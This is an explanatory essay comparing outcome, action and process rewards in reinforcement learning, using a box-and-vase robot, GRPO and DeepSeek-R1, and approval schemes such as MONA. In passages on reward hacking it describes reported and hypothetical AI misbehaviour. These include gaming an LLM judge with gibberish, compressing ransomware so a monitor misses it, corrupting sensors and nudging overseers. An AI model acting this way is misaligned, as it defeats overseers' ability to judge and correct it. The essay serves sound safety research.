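# What a learned reward should judge: outcomes, actions or the process between them

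## What a learned reward is and what it can judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. For a board game, a person can write that rule in one line, such as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For messier tasks, even specialists get it wrong. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a test of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that drives well and crashes halfway through its trip than to a car that never leaves its parking space. For example, if each step of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, four good steps followed by a crash total 3, while staying parked totals 0.

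A learned reward is a scoring function that an algorithm fits to human judgements or demonstrations, rather than one a person writes by hand. The agent then trains to maximise its score. Chatbot developers use this method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The scoring function can score the resulting state of the world, the action, the step from one state to the next, or the whole course of events. Researchers disagree about which of these is best and which is safest. Their arguments use a few technical terms, which are easiest to learn from an example.

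### A robot, a box and a vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They wrote that the robot will probably knock over the vase if it gets reward only for moving the box.

Suppose the robot has to carry the box from a door to a shelf. The short route goes straight through the hall and takes 2 steps, but the robot smashes a vase on the first step. The long route goes around the hall, takes 4 steps and damages nothing.

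The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some *state* s, for instance "robot at the door, holding the box". The agent picks an *action* a, and the world moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The state must therefore include everything about the past that still affects the future. The triple (s, a, s′) is a *transition*, and a chain of transitions is a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions, possibly with some randomness.

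The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount rate*. Suppose γ is 0.9 and reaching the shelf gives a reward of 1. The short route reaches the shelf on the second step, so the reward is discounted once and the return is 0.9. The long route reaches it on the fourth step, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. The short route has the higher return, so the robot goes through the vase. If the step that breaks the vase also carries a penalty of 2, the short route's return falls to −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. The long route's return is unchanged, so the robot goes around the vase.

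| Route | Steps | Return if only arrival counts | Return with a penalty of 2 for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Long, breaks nothing | 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The short route's lead in the third column is only 0.171, and all of it comes from the discount. With γ = 1 the two routes would tie. Yet that lead is enough to make the robot break the vase. Amodei and colleagues worry more generally that an objective covering one aspect of the environment leaves the agent indifferent to the others, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. Any penalty above 0.171 would make the robot go around the vase. The hard part is thinking of the vase beforehand, along with the electrical socket and the walls.

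Another way to save the vase is for an overseer to look at both routes and approve "go round". The overseer scores the action before anything has broken.

Three more quantities come up constantly. The *value function* V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The Q-function and the value function hang together through the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next reward and everything after it:

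Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the door to choose its route and then sticks to it. If only arrival counts, the value at the door is the average of 0.9 and 0.729, which is 0.8145. The short route has an advantage of 0.0855 and the long one −0.0855. With the vase penalty, the value at the door is −0.1855, and the advantages become −0.9145 for the short route and 0.9145 for the long one.

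A reward is part of the task's definition, whereas values and advantages also depend on what the agent will do later. The first step of the long route, for example, earns a reward of zero but has a Q-value of 0.729. Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF use both senses without always saying which.

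### How an algorithm gets a reward from people

One source of data is demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert at work. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analyse several such assumptions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One is Boltzmann rationality, under which the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β A\*(s, a)), where A\* is the advantage under the best policy and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action.

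Suppose ten removal workers each carry the box the long way round, and β is 10. If the reward depended only on arrival, each worker would go the long way with a probability of about 0.15, and the probability of all ten doing so would be less than one in a hundred million. Under the reward with the vase penalty, all ten would almost certainly go the long way, so the algorithm favours that reward.

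Comparisons are the more common source today. A person looks at two trajectories, or two fragments, and picks the better one. The usual model of the choice, which goes by the name of Bradley–Terry, makes the probability of picking trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 depend on the difference in return:

P(2 over 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

With β = 1 and the returns from the last column of the table, the difference is 1.829, and the model predicts that a judge picks the long route about 86% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only differences. For chatbots, the two items are usually two answers to the same prompt. The labellers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, ranked 4 to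 9 answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The third source is step labels. A labeller marks each step of a worked solution as correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and a *process reward model* learns to predict these marks. According to Lambert, a mark records whether the step is right, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on a promising track. Researchers call this kind of feedback *process supervision*. In *outcome supervision*, the only feedback is on the final result.

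An *outcome reward model* learns from that single label. In the common version, training copies the label "correct" or "incorrect" onto every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) of the solution. The finished model then outputs a probability of success at each token, so its output looks at least as detailed as that of a process reward model. But nobody checked the reasoning in the training solutions, so if a solution reached the right answer through two errors that cancelled out, every token in it is labeled correct.

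### Four kinds of input

The *reward domain* is the kind of thing a reward function takes as input. There are four that matter here.

A *state reward*, R(s), scores a situation. For example, it might give 1 whenever the box is on the shelf, however the box got there. If the state describes only the positions of the robot and the box, two routes that leave them in the same positions end in the same state and get the same reward.

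An *action reward*, R(s, a), scores an action taken in a situation. It can penalize effort, or the choice to set off into the hall. The overseer's verdict at the door is also an action reward. It belongs to a special case called *approval*, which scores an action by how good its consequences are likely to be.

A *transition reward*, R(s, a, s′), also depends on the state the action leads to. The vase penalty fits most naturally here, since it applies when the vase is whole before the step and broken after it. Transition rewards differ from action rewards when the outcome depends on chance. If the robot's action breaks the vase only half the time, a transition reward subtracts 2 when the vase breaks and nothing when it doesn't. An action reward has to subtract the same amount in both cases, and subtracting 1 gives the same average.

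A *trajectory reward* gives one number to the whole history, as a judge might after watching a recording of the robot's trip. The return also scores a trajectory, but it has to be a discounted sum of scores for single steps. A trajectory reward need not be such a sum, so it can depend on whether the robot passed the same spot twice, which can't be determined from any single step.

Each domain contains the ones before it. A state reward is a transition reward that happens to ignore the action and the next state.

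### Why adding detail to the state does not settle the matter

Formally, the domains differ less than this list suggests. In the example of the transition reward with the vase penalty, we can add a yes-or-no entry, "vase broken", to the state and let each step earn the reward of the state it leads into. A state reward can then give 1 for the shelf and subtract 2 wherever the vase is broken. The robot goes around the vase because the short route is penalized in both of the states it passes through, for a total of −2 + 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −2.9.

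That is the right decision, but the total is wrong. This reward subtracts points whenever a vase is in a broken state, so a robot that walked into a room after somebody else had smashed the vase would also lose points. For an exact match, the entry has to be "vase broken on the step just taken". The penalty then applies only once, and the short route totals −1.1 as before.

The trick works in general, because any transition reward becomes a state reward if every state also records the previous state and the last action. A classic student problem, *Exercise 17.6*, asks for the conversion in two stages, first from R(s, a, s′) to R(s, a) and then to R(s), so that the optimal policies correspond exactly. If the state records the complete history, a trajectory reward can be converted too. These larger states can be numerous, since a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions can have up to 10 million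 transitions to record. But their number is finite, and Skalse and colleagues accordingly call the choice of domain "usually a formality" when somebody is modelling a task.

They don't extend this to rewards that an algorithm learns from data. A person who writes down a task can define its states at will, but a learning algorithm has only the recorded data, which may contain nothing about the added entries. Skalse and colleagues observe that, in that case, choosing a narrow domain amounts to assuming that the true reward does not depend on the next state, or on the action.

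Suppose that judges watch both of the robot's trips and prefer the long one, and that the learner receives their preferences and a log of the robot's positions that leaves out the vase. A state reward on positions can still fit all the preferences by penalizing the spot in the hall where the vase stood. If someone then moves the vase into the corridor, the learned reward keeps the robot out of the empty hall and sends it into the vase. The data recorded which trip the judges preferred but not why. Defining the state to include the vase would not have helped, because the log had no data on it.

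A narrow domain has the advantage of leaving fewer candidate rewards that fit the same data. For instance, it rules out many cases of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for some function Φ of states, without changing the best policies. How useful this is depends on whether the assumption behind the narrow domain is true, and it may not be possible to tell from the data.

### Three choices that debates run together

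People who argue for "judging outcomes" or "judging actions" are often arguing about more than the reward function's input. They tend to combine that choice with at least two others, which can vary separately.

One separate question is what the judge has seen when giving the score. The overseer at the door gives *foresight* feedback, before the consequences are visible. A second overseer might watch films of both routes and then score the same action, "go round", in the same state. This is *hindsight* feedback, but the reward domain has not changed. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, builds a training method on this distinction. It defines a person's foresight value as the utility they expect given their own prediction of what will happen. The person forms that prediction while interacting with the AI system, so the system's output can distort it. *RLHS*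 therefore shows judges simulated consequences before they give their feedback.

The other is how far ahead training optimises. If the discount rate is 0, the agent is trained to maximise only the next reward. With a reward for arrival alone, both first steps at the door then score 0, so training favours neither step, nor setting off at all. With the vase penalty, the robot learns to avoid the hall, but nothing rewards it for moving towards the shelf until it is one step away. An overseer's approval can guide it from the start, because the overseer has already considered where each step leads. If "go round" scores 1 and "go through" scores 0, an agent trained only on the next score learns to go round. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination and calls it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

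The choices can be made separately, but some combinations work badly. Suppose the overseer gives 1 to every sensible step, and training adds up the scores with a discount of 0.9 per step. Four steps on the long route then earn 3.439. A six-step detour earns 4.686 if each step looks sensible when the robot takes it, even though the box arrives later. The overseer already considered the eventual delivery when scoring each step, so the sum counts the delivery several times.

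In control theory and most of the older work on reinforcement learning, an "outcome" is a state of the world, such as a box being on the shelf or a vase being broken. In language model training, it usually means the final answer, and an outcome label records whether that answer was correct. If a chatbot answers a medical question, for example, the label records whether the answer matched the answer key. It doesn't record what happened to a patient who followed the advice, which would be an outcome in the control theory sense.

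Standard RLHF has no world states in the usual sense. In Lambert's description, the prompt serves as the state, the entire answer is a single action, no transition follows, and one reward covers the whole response. Based on its inputs, a chatbot's reward model is therefore an action reward, or a trajectory reward if each token is treated as an action. In either case, it does not score a state of the world that the answer brought about. Knox goes further and says that the "reward function" in RLHF is not a reward function in the field's usual sense. The two senses of "outcome" are closer when a language model works as an agent, editing files or running programs over many steps, because the final result is then a state of something outside the text.

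The ambiguity affects how people read advice. Knox's rule for designers is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." In the lecture, an outcome is whatever matters about a trajectory, such as a win, a crash or the time taken to reach a goal. Someone who works on language models could easily read the rule as advice to grade final answers and not the reasoning.

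## The case for judging outcomes

Knox's rule reflects the fact that designers usually care about results. The designer of the delivery robot wants the box on the shelf and the vase unbroken, and the robot's steps matter only because of their results. A reward for steps has to include a theory of which steps lead to a good result, and if that theory is wrong, the agent learns the mistake. A reward for the result needs no such theory, and it may stay valid in a new building where the old route no longer exists.

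Silver and Sutton take this argument furthest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that rewards based on an expert's prediction of an action's results usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which are signals from the environment, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result.

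### Means that no judge would have thought of

The standard example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a black stone in an empty area on the fifth line. It estimated that 1 human player in 10,000 would have played there, according to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. He writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

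AlphaGo learned from thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. A program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen move 37, and professionals scoring each move as it was played would probably have given it a low score. The move's one merit was that it helped to win the game, which was what the reward measured.

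Programs have found similarly surprising strategies in other games. AlphaZero, a successor that started from the rules alone, found new strategies in chess, which people had already analysed heavily with computers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives two more examples, the unusually large bets made by the poker program Libratus and an unusual strategy in the board game Diplomacy that completely abandons the player's home territory.

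These are all games with a clear winner, as critics of outcome rewards point out. *MONA*, which proposes training on an overseer's approval, concedes that no human overseer could have predicted how good move 37 was, and that approval training would miss excellent strategies that people can't understand. But it argues that move 37 was good because the rules of Go settle exactly who has won. Where the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or could be exploiting an error in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. This seems largely right, because the argument that outcome rewards find strategies nobody foresaw depends on how reliably the outcome can be checked.

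### How outcome training works for a language model

Checking the outcome works very well for some language tasks. When a maths problem has a known numerical answer, the grader only has to compare two numbers, however long the solution is. Checking the steps would mean reading the whole solution.

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward r, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each solution with its group:

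A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. The correct solutions lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct solution therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

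*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the group mean is a sensible baseline because it estimates the value function for the problem, so subtracting it from an answer's reward estimates the advantage of the whole answer. The algorithm then assigns this estimate to every token in the answer. Training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. Newer methods try to vary the credit between tokens, but *SAEPO* (2026) still describes a single shared number as typical.

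| Correct solutions out of 8 | Credit for each token of a correct solution | Credit for each token of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to credit | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to credit |

A rare success gets a lot of credit, which helps the model learn an unusual method that works. But if all eight solutions in a group fail, the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens in about 92% of groups when the model solves a problem 1% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters got zero reward on 45.6% of the problems in a common maths collection, and on 39.9% after one pass of training. It uses a process reward model for the problems where every attempt fails.

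### Credit for a false step

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and one solution crosses out the two 6s to get 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid method. If 2 of the 8 solutions reach the right answer, every token in this one gets +1.73, including the ones that cross out the 6s. Another solution might correctly divide top and bottom by 16 and then miscopy the answer as 1/5. Every token in that solution gets −0.58, including the ones that do the valid division.

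In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy criticized training on outcomes alone. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and training then reinforces those approaches too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number at the end.

The defence is that much of this error averages out. Imagine a useless detour that appears in 1 of the 2 correct solutions and 3 of the 6 wrong ones. Its total credit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero before rounding, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Crossing out digits gets less credit than the detour over a varied set of problems, because it gives the wrong answer for most fractions. For example, it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. But the averaging takes a great many samples, and it doesn't help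 with a bad habit that keeps producing right answers on the training problems. Agrawal and colleagues warn about shortcuts of this kind.

There is some evidence that rewarding only results can teach a model about steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a worked solution, think it through, label each step as valid or invalid, and then give a verdict on the whole. The reward depended only on the verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score at finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. They think this happened because a model that notices bad steps gives better verdicts. They expect the effect to weaken where the model can guess the verdict some other way, or where the steps only loosely determine the result. The gain was indeed smaller on records of AI agents using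 tools, from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Rewarding accepted proofs avoids the 16/64 problem in formal mathematics, because a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. According to Silver and Sutton, the program AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with such a checker.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

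*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a large test of outcome training. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after general pre-training, without first training it on solutions written by people. A rule compared the model's final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran its code against test cases. Another rule rewarded it for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

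Training used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions in total, and no person had to grade any of them. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, though DeepSeek had not taught it to.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and the paper reports three problems with them:

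- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling is too slow to scale up.
- A learned step judge leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

Learned judges of results are also vulnerable to reward hacking, and DeepSeek kept them out of its reasoning training as well. So it was choosing fixed rules over learned models as well as results over steps. Karpathy describes a model that learned in training to let its maths solutions trail off into "dhdhdhdh" because a language model judge gave them full marks. A rule that compares two numbers doesn't have this weakness, because it ignores the text around the answer. However, *DeepSeek-R1* grants that process reward models are good at picking the best of several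 finished answers, and says that its own failures don't prove the approach can't work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, but its reward did not measure either problem. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The designers kept it even though it made performance slightly worse, so they evidently cared about more than the final answer.

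Leading laboratories continued to back training on results in 2026. Hassabis wrote in March that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach inspired by AlphaGo. He didn't specify the rewards. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is going further and using no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company.

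### The reward hypothesis

This confidence rests on a more general claim, Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Silver and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2021, that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities.

If the hypothesis is true, any goal a designer has can in principle become a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. The designer's preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them, must satisfy five conditions:

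- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step, but changes nothing else about it.

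A reward for single steps whose discounted sum ranks everything as the designer does exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

Continuity is harder to accept than it looks, because it requires the designer to tolerate some small chance of a child being injured to get a box delivered. Someone who refuses that risk at any odds has a goal that no such reward can express. One might answer that people accept such odds whenever they send out a delivery van. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the broader complaint that the hypothesis excludes goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

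Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports rewards in general more than outcome rewards. The reward in Bowling and colleagues' theorem depends on an observation and an action, so it could just as well score the agent's actions.

### When no exact checker exists

One objection to outcome rewards is that most valuable tasks have no exact checker. No rule can determine whether an essay is good or whether advice to a patient was wise. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this problem for writing and calls large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. DeepSeek used a learned model of preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said AI's progress is uneven partly because code either passes or fails its tests, whereas writing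 is much harder to judge.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of things to measure. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward, then adjust it based on the user's satisfaction. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and their report should be a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

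The person who eats the cake can recognise a good result without having been able to foresee it. Such hindsight feedback removes much of the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain about, but it works best for results that arrive soon and that people can perceive. The other measurements are stand-ins, as resting heart rate is for health, and an agent free to choose its own means may find some that improve the number and nothing else. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will be powerful, but strongly disputes that anybody knows how to make them care about human welfare.

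A defender of outcome rewards can also argue that judging steps doesn't necessarily help. If nobody can say what makes an essay good, it is unclear how anybody could score its third paragraph for leading to a good essay. This argument is fair for essays but less convincing for a thirty-year pension plan. The plan's result will come far too late to train on, but an accountant can check its assumptions now.

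## The case for judging actions

An accountant who checks a pension plan's assumptions judges an action before its consequences occur. Some AI safety researchers want to train agents mainly on such judgements. They argue that training then rewards only what the judge understands, and that the agent earns no reward for effects the judge did not foresee.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to *approval-directed agents*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

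Christiano argued that judging actions is easier for the overseer. Scoring outcomes for a very capable agent could mean evaluating the entire future that the agent brings about, whereas scoring an action only requires judging the choice at hand. Developers could start with a weak agent and an ordinary human overseer and then strengthen both together. The overseer's mistakes should also do less damage. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work but doesn't pursue a distorted goal with all its ability.

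When an overseer judges actions, the agent acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer. This limits how well the agent can perform, which is what Silver and Sutton object to.

The ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. Now suppose the overseer would give the detour 0.995 if the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a little time. The detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995, and the agent takes it.

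### Tasks whose results come too late

Stuhlmüller and Byun took up the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which sets out the strategy of Ought, a non-profit lab that was building an AI research assistant. They point out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though nobody had seen a similar telescope succeed.

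Ought wanted to build AI systems that people could trust for the same reason. A developer would split a long task into short steps, each of which makes sense on its own, then train the system on human demonstrations or feedback for each step. To find out whether iron supplements help, for instance, the system would clarify the question, search for papers, discard irrelevant or badly biased studies and summarise the rest.

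One reason for working this way is that many results, such as those of the pension plan or the long-term effects of a vaccine, come too late to train on. Data on what keeps people watching videos, or persuades them in short conversations, comes much faster. The research organization Ought therefore expected outcome training to improve AI at those tasks sooner than at policy or long-range planning, and thought the world needed the reverse.

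Outcome measures are also often proxies for the results people want. A capable system will eventually game them by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution if that is easier than producing those results.

Ought illustrates the difference with a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. A mixed version shortlists options that look good in advance, then chooses between them by their predicted long-term returns.

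Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that process-based systems might not last, because a developer can almost always improve any one metric by training the whole system on it, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. They hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject such changes to itself. A commenter on Ought's post doubted this, since the people maintaining the system would have no reason to build in such a rule and would face strong pressure to optimise for results. DeepSeek's later success with outcome training suggests that this pressure exists.

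### Plans that look good before anyone carries them out

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, applied the idea to plans. The AI is trained to produce plans for X that look good to humans, and never to accomplish X. Its reward depends on whether a plan makes sense to them, and rarely or never on how the plan turns out. An AI rewarded for results could raise its score by interfering with almost anything in the world, while one rewarded for plans would have to influence the person who reads and approves them. Karnofsky considers this approval process much simpler, and thinks the change drastically reduces a major source of risk.

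Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, worked out what the training would involve:

1. The AI thinks in a "box". It can't contact people or send data to the internet, although it may read a saved copy of the internet.
2. It proposes one step in the real world, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, an auditor rates the step before anyone carries it out.
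4. The rating changes only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous step.

When there is no audit, a simple program can send the email immediately, so the AI can still get things done. Process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense allows the AI's thinking to be completely opaque, even if it spends five hours on unreadable brainstorming before a single email. Byrnes reads Ought's version as stricter, because it is meant to limit how much opaque computation happens between steps.

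Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about whether the box is essential. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky treats it as a separate precaution. He writes that the hope is merely that an AI might not develop unintended behaviour if training doesn't specifically reinforce it. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that has unmonitored internet access while it works on a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The box seems to matter here because, if the AI does something harmful online that improves its proposal, the auditor's good rating reinforces the harmful behaviour along with the proposal.

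### MONA's objective

*MONA* turns these ideas into a training objective. In each state, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the reward now plus the discounted value of everything that follows:

π(s) = argmax over a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

Here "argmax" means the action that makes the bracket largest. A purely short-sighted agent drops the second term, which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA drops it too, but adds a score from the overseer:

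π(s) = argmax over a of [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

The term r_I is the immediate reward from the environment, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Both objectives add something about the future to the immediate reward, but they get it from different places. In ordinary training, the agent tries things and the algorithm passes credit for later rewards back to earlier steps, which is how the agent finds strategies that nobody suggested. In MONA, the algorithm passes no credit back, so any foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer's prediction. Process supervision alone doesn't stop credit from passing back, because if the algorithm adds up the step scores, an early step can still earn credit for raising later scores.

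Suppose there is a hatch next to the robot's door, and the overseer doesn't know what it is for. Under ordinary training, the robot will sooner or later open it by chance. The algorithm will credit the robot for opening it if the hatch is a shortcut to the shelf, but also if opening it makes the arrival sensor record a delivery that never happened. Under MONA, the overseer sees no use in opening the hatch and gives it no approval, so training doesn't favour it in either case.

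*MONA* gives a more worrying example, in which an agent in training to make money with a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A monitor scans its outgoing code and penalises the malicious parts. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone, so the agent has no reason to learn to do it, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. In the paper's small experiments with language models and a gridworld, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacks that ordinary training produced.

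In principle, short-sighted training need not make the agent worse at its task. If r_A equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, then r_I + r_A is that policy's Q-function, so an agent that picks the action with the highest total at every step follows the best policy.

Approval based on a mediocre expert can help as well. Take the expert who tosses a coin at the door, with the penalty of 2 for breaking the vase. The expert's average return is −0.1855. An overseer who knows what usually follows each first step would score them like this:

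| First step | r_I | r_A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | −2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Round the hall | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A MONA agent always goes round and earns 0.729, whereas a perfect imitator would keep tossing the coin. *MONA* proves that, in general, if the approval matches the expert's values, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. But real overseers have to estimate those values, and the proofs don't cover errors in their estimates.

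### Six ways to build approval

The main rule is that r_A should not depend on what the action led to. The approval could come from a hand-written formula, a model of human ratings or another AI that looks for signs of good reasoning. Scoring can happen offline, so it can be slow and expensive. For example, an overseer could commission a research project to judge one decision.

*MONA* ranks six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Suppose the agent proposes to cut the price of a product.

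1. The overseer imagines finishing the job personally after the price cut, and approves if the cut would help. This is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the cut will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so this allows more strategies. The paper expects it to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in its main experiments.
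3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The traders may foresee that the cut will score well for a reason the overseer would reject, and bet on it without telling anyone why.
4. The overseer actually finishes the job, in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and bases the approval on the result. The agent can now gain by nudging the overseer into completing a reward hack unawares.
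5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the overseer scores what happens. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is imperfect, the agent at least gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the job in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards that follow, just as an ordinary algorithm would. The sum r_I + r_A is then an ordinary return, and MONA has become ordinary reinforcement learning.

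Calling a reward "approval" therefore guarantees very little, because an overseer who watches the results before scoring each action puts back most of what MONA removes, even if the discount rate is still 0. By this ranking, the simulated hindsight in *RLHS* is one of the riskier designs. It was meant for a different problem, sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. MONA can't prevent sycophancy because it can happen within a single answer. *MONA* argues that foresight feedback, combined with other methods that help judges assess single answers, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

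### Step size and horizon

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A step might be one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Step size matters because MONA removes the incentive only for hacks that need several steps. If an agent can write and launch a trading program in one step, a whole fraudulent scheme can fit inside that step.

*MONA* advises designers to use the largest step that they can evaluate accurately and that is safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. The steps may be quite long for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a strongly superhuman one.

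Designers can also let the agent look a little further ahead. In the *M-step* variant, it maximises the expected value of

r_I(now) + γ r_I(next step) + … + γᴹ r_I(M steps ahead) + r_A(the step after that)

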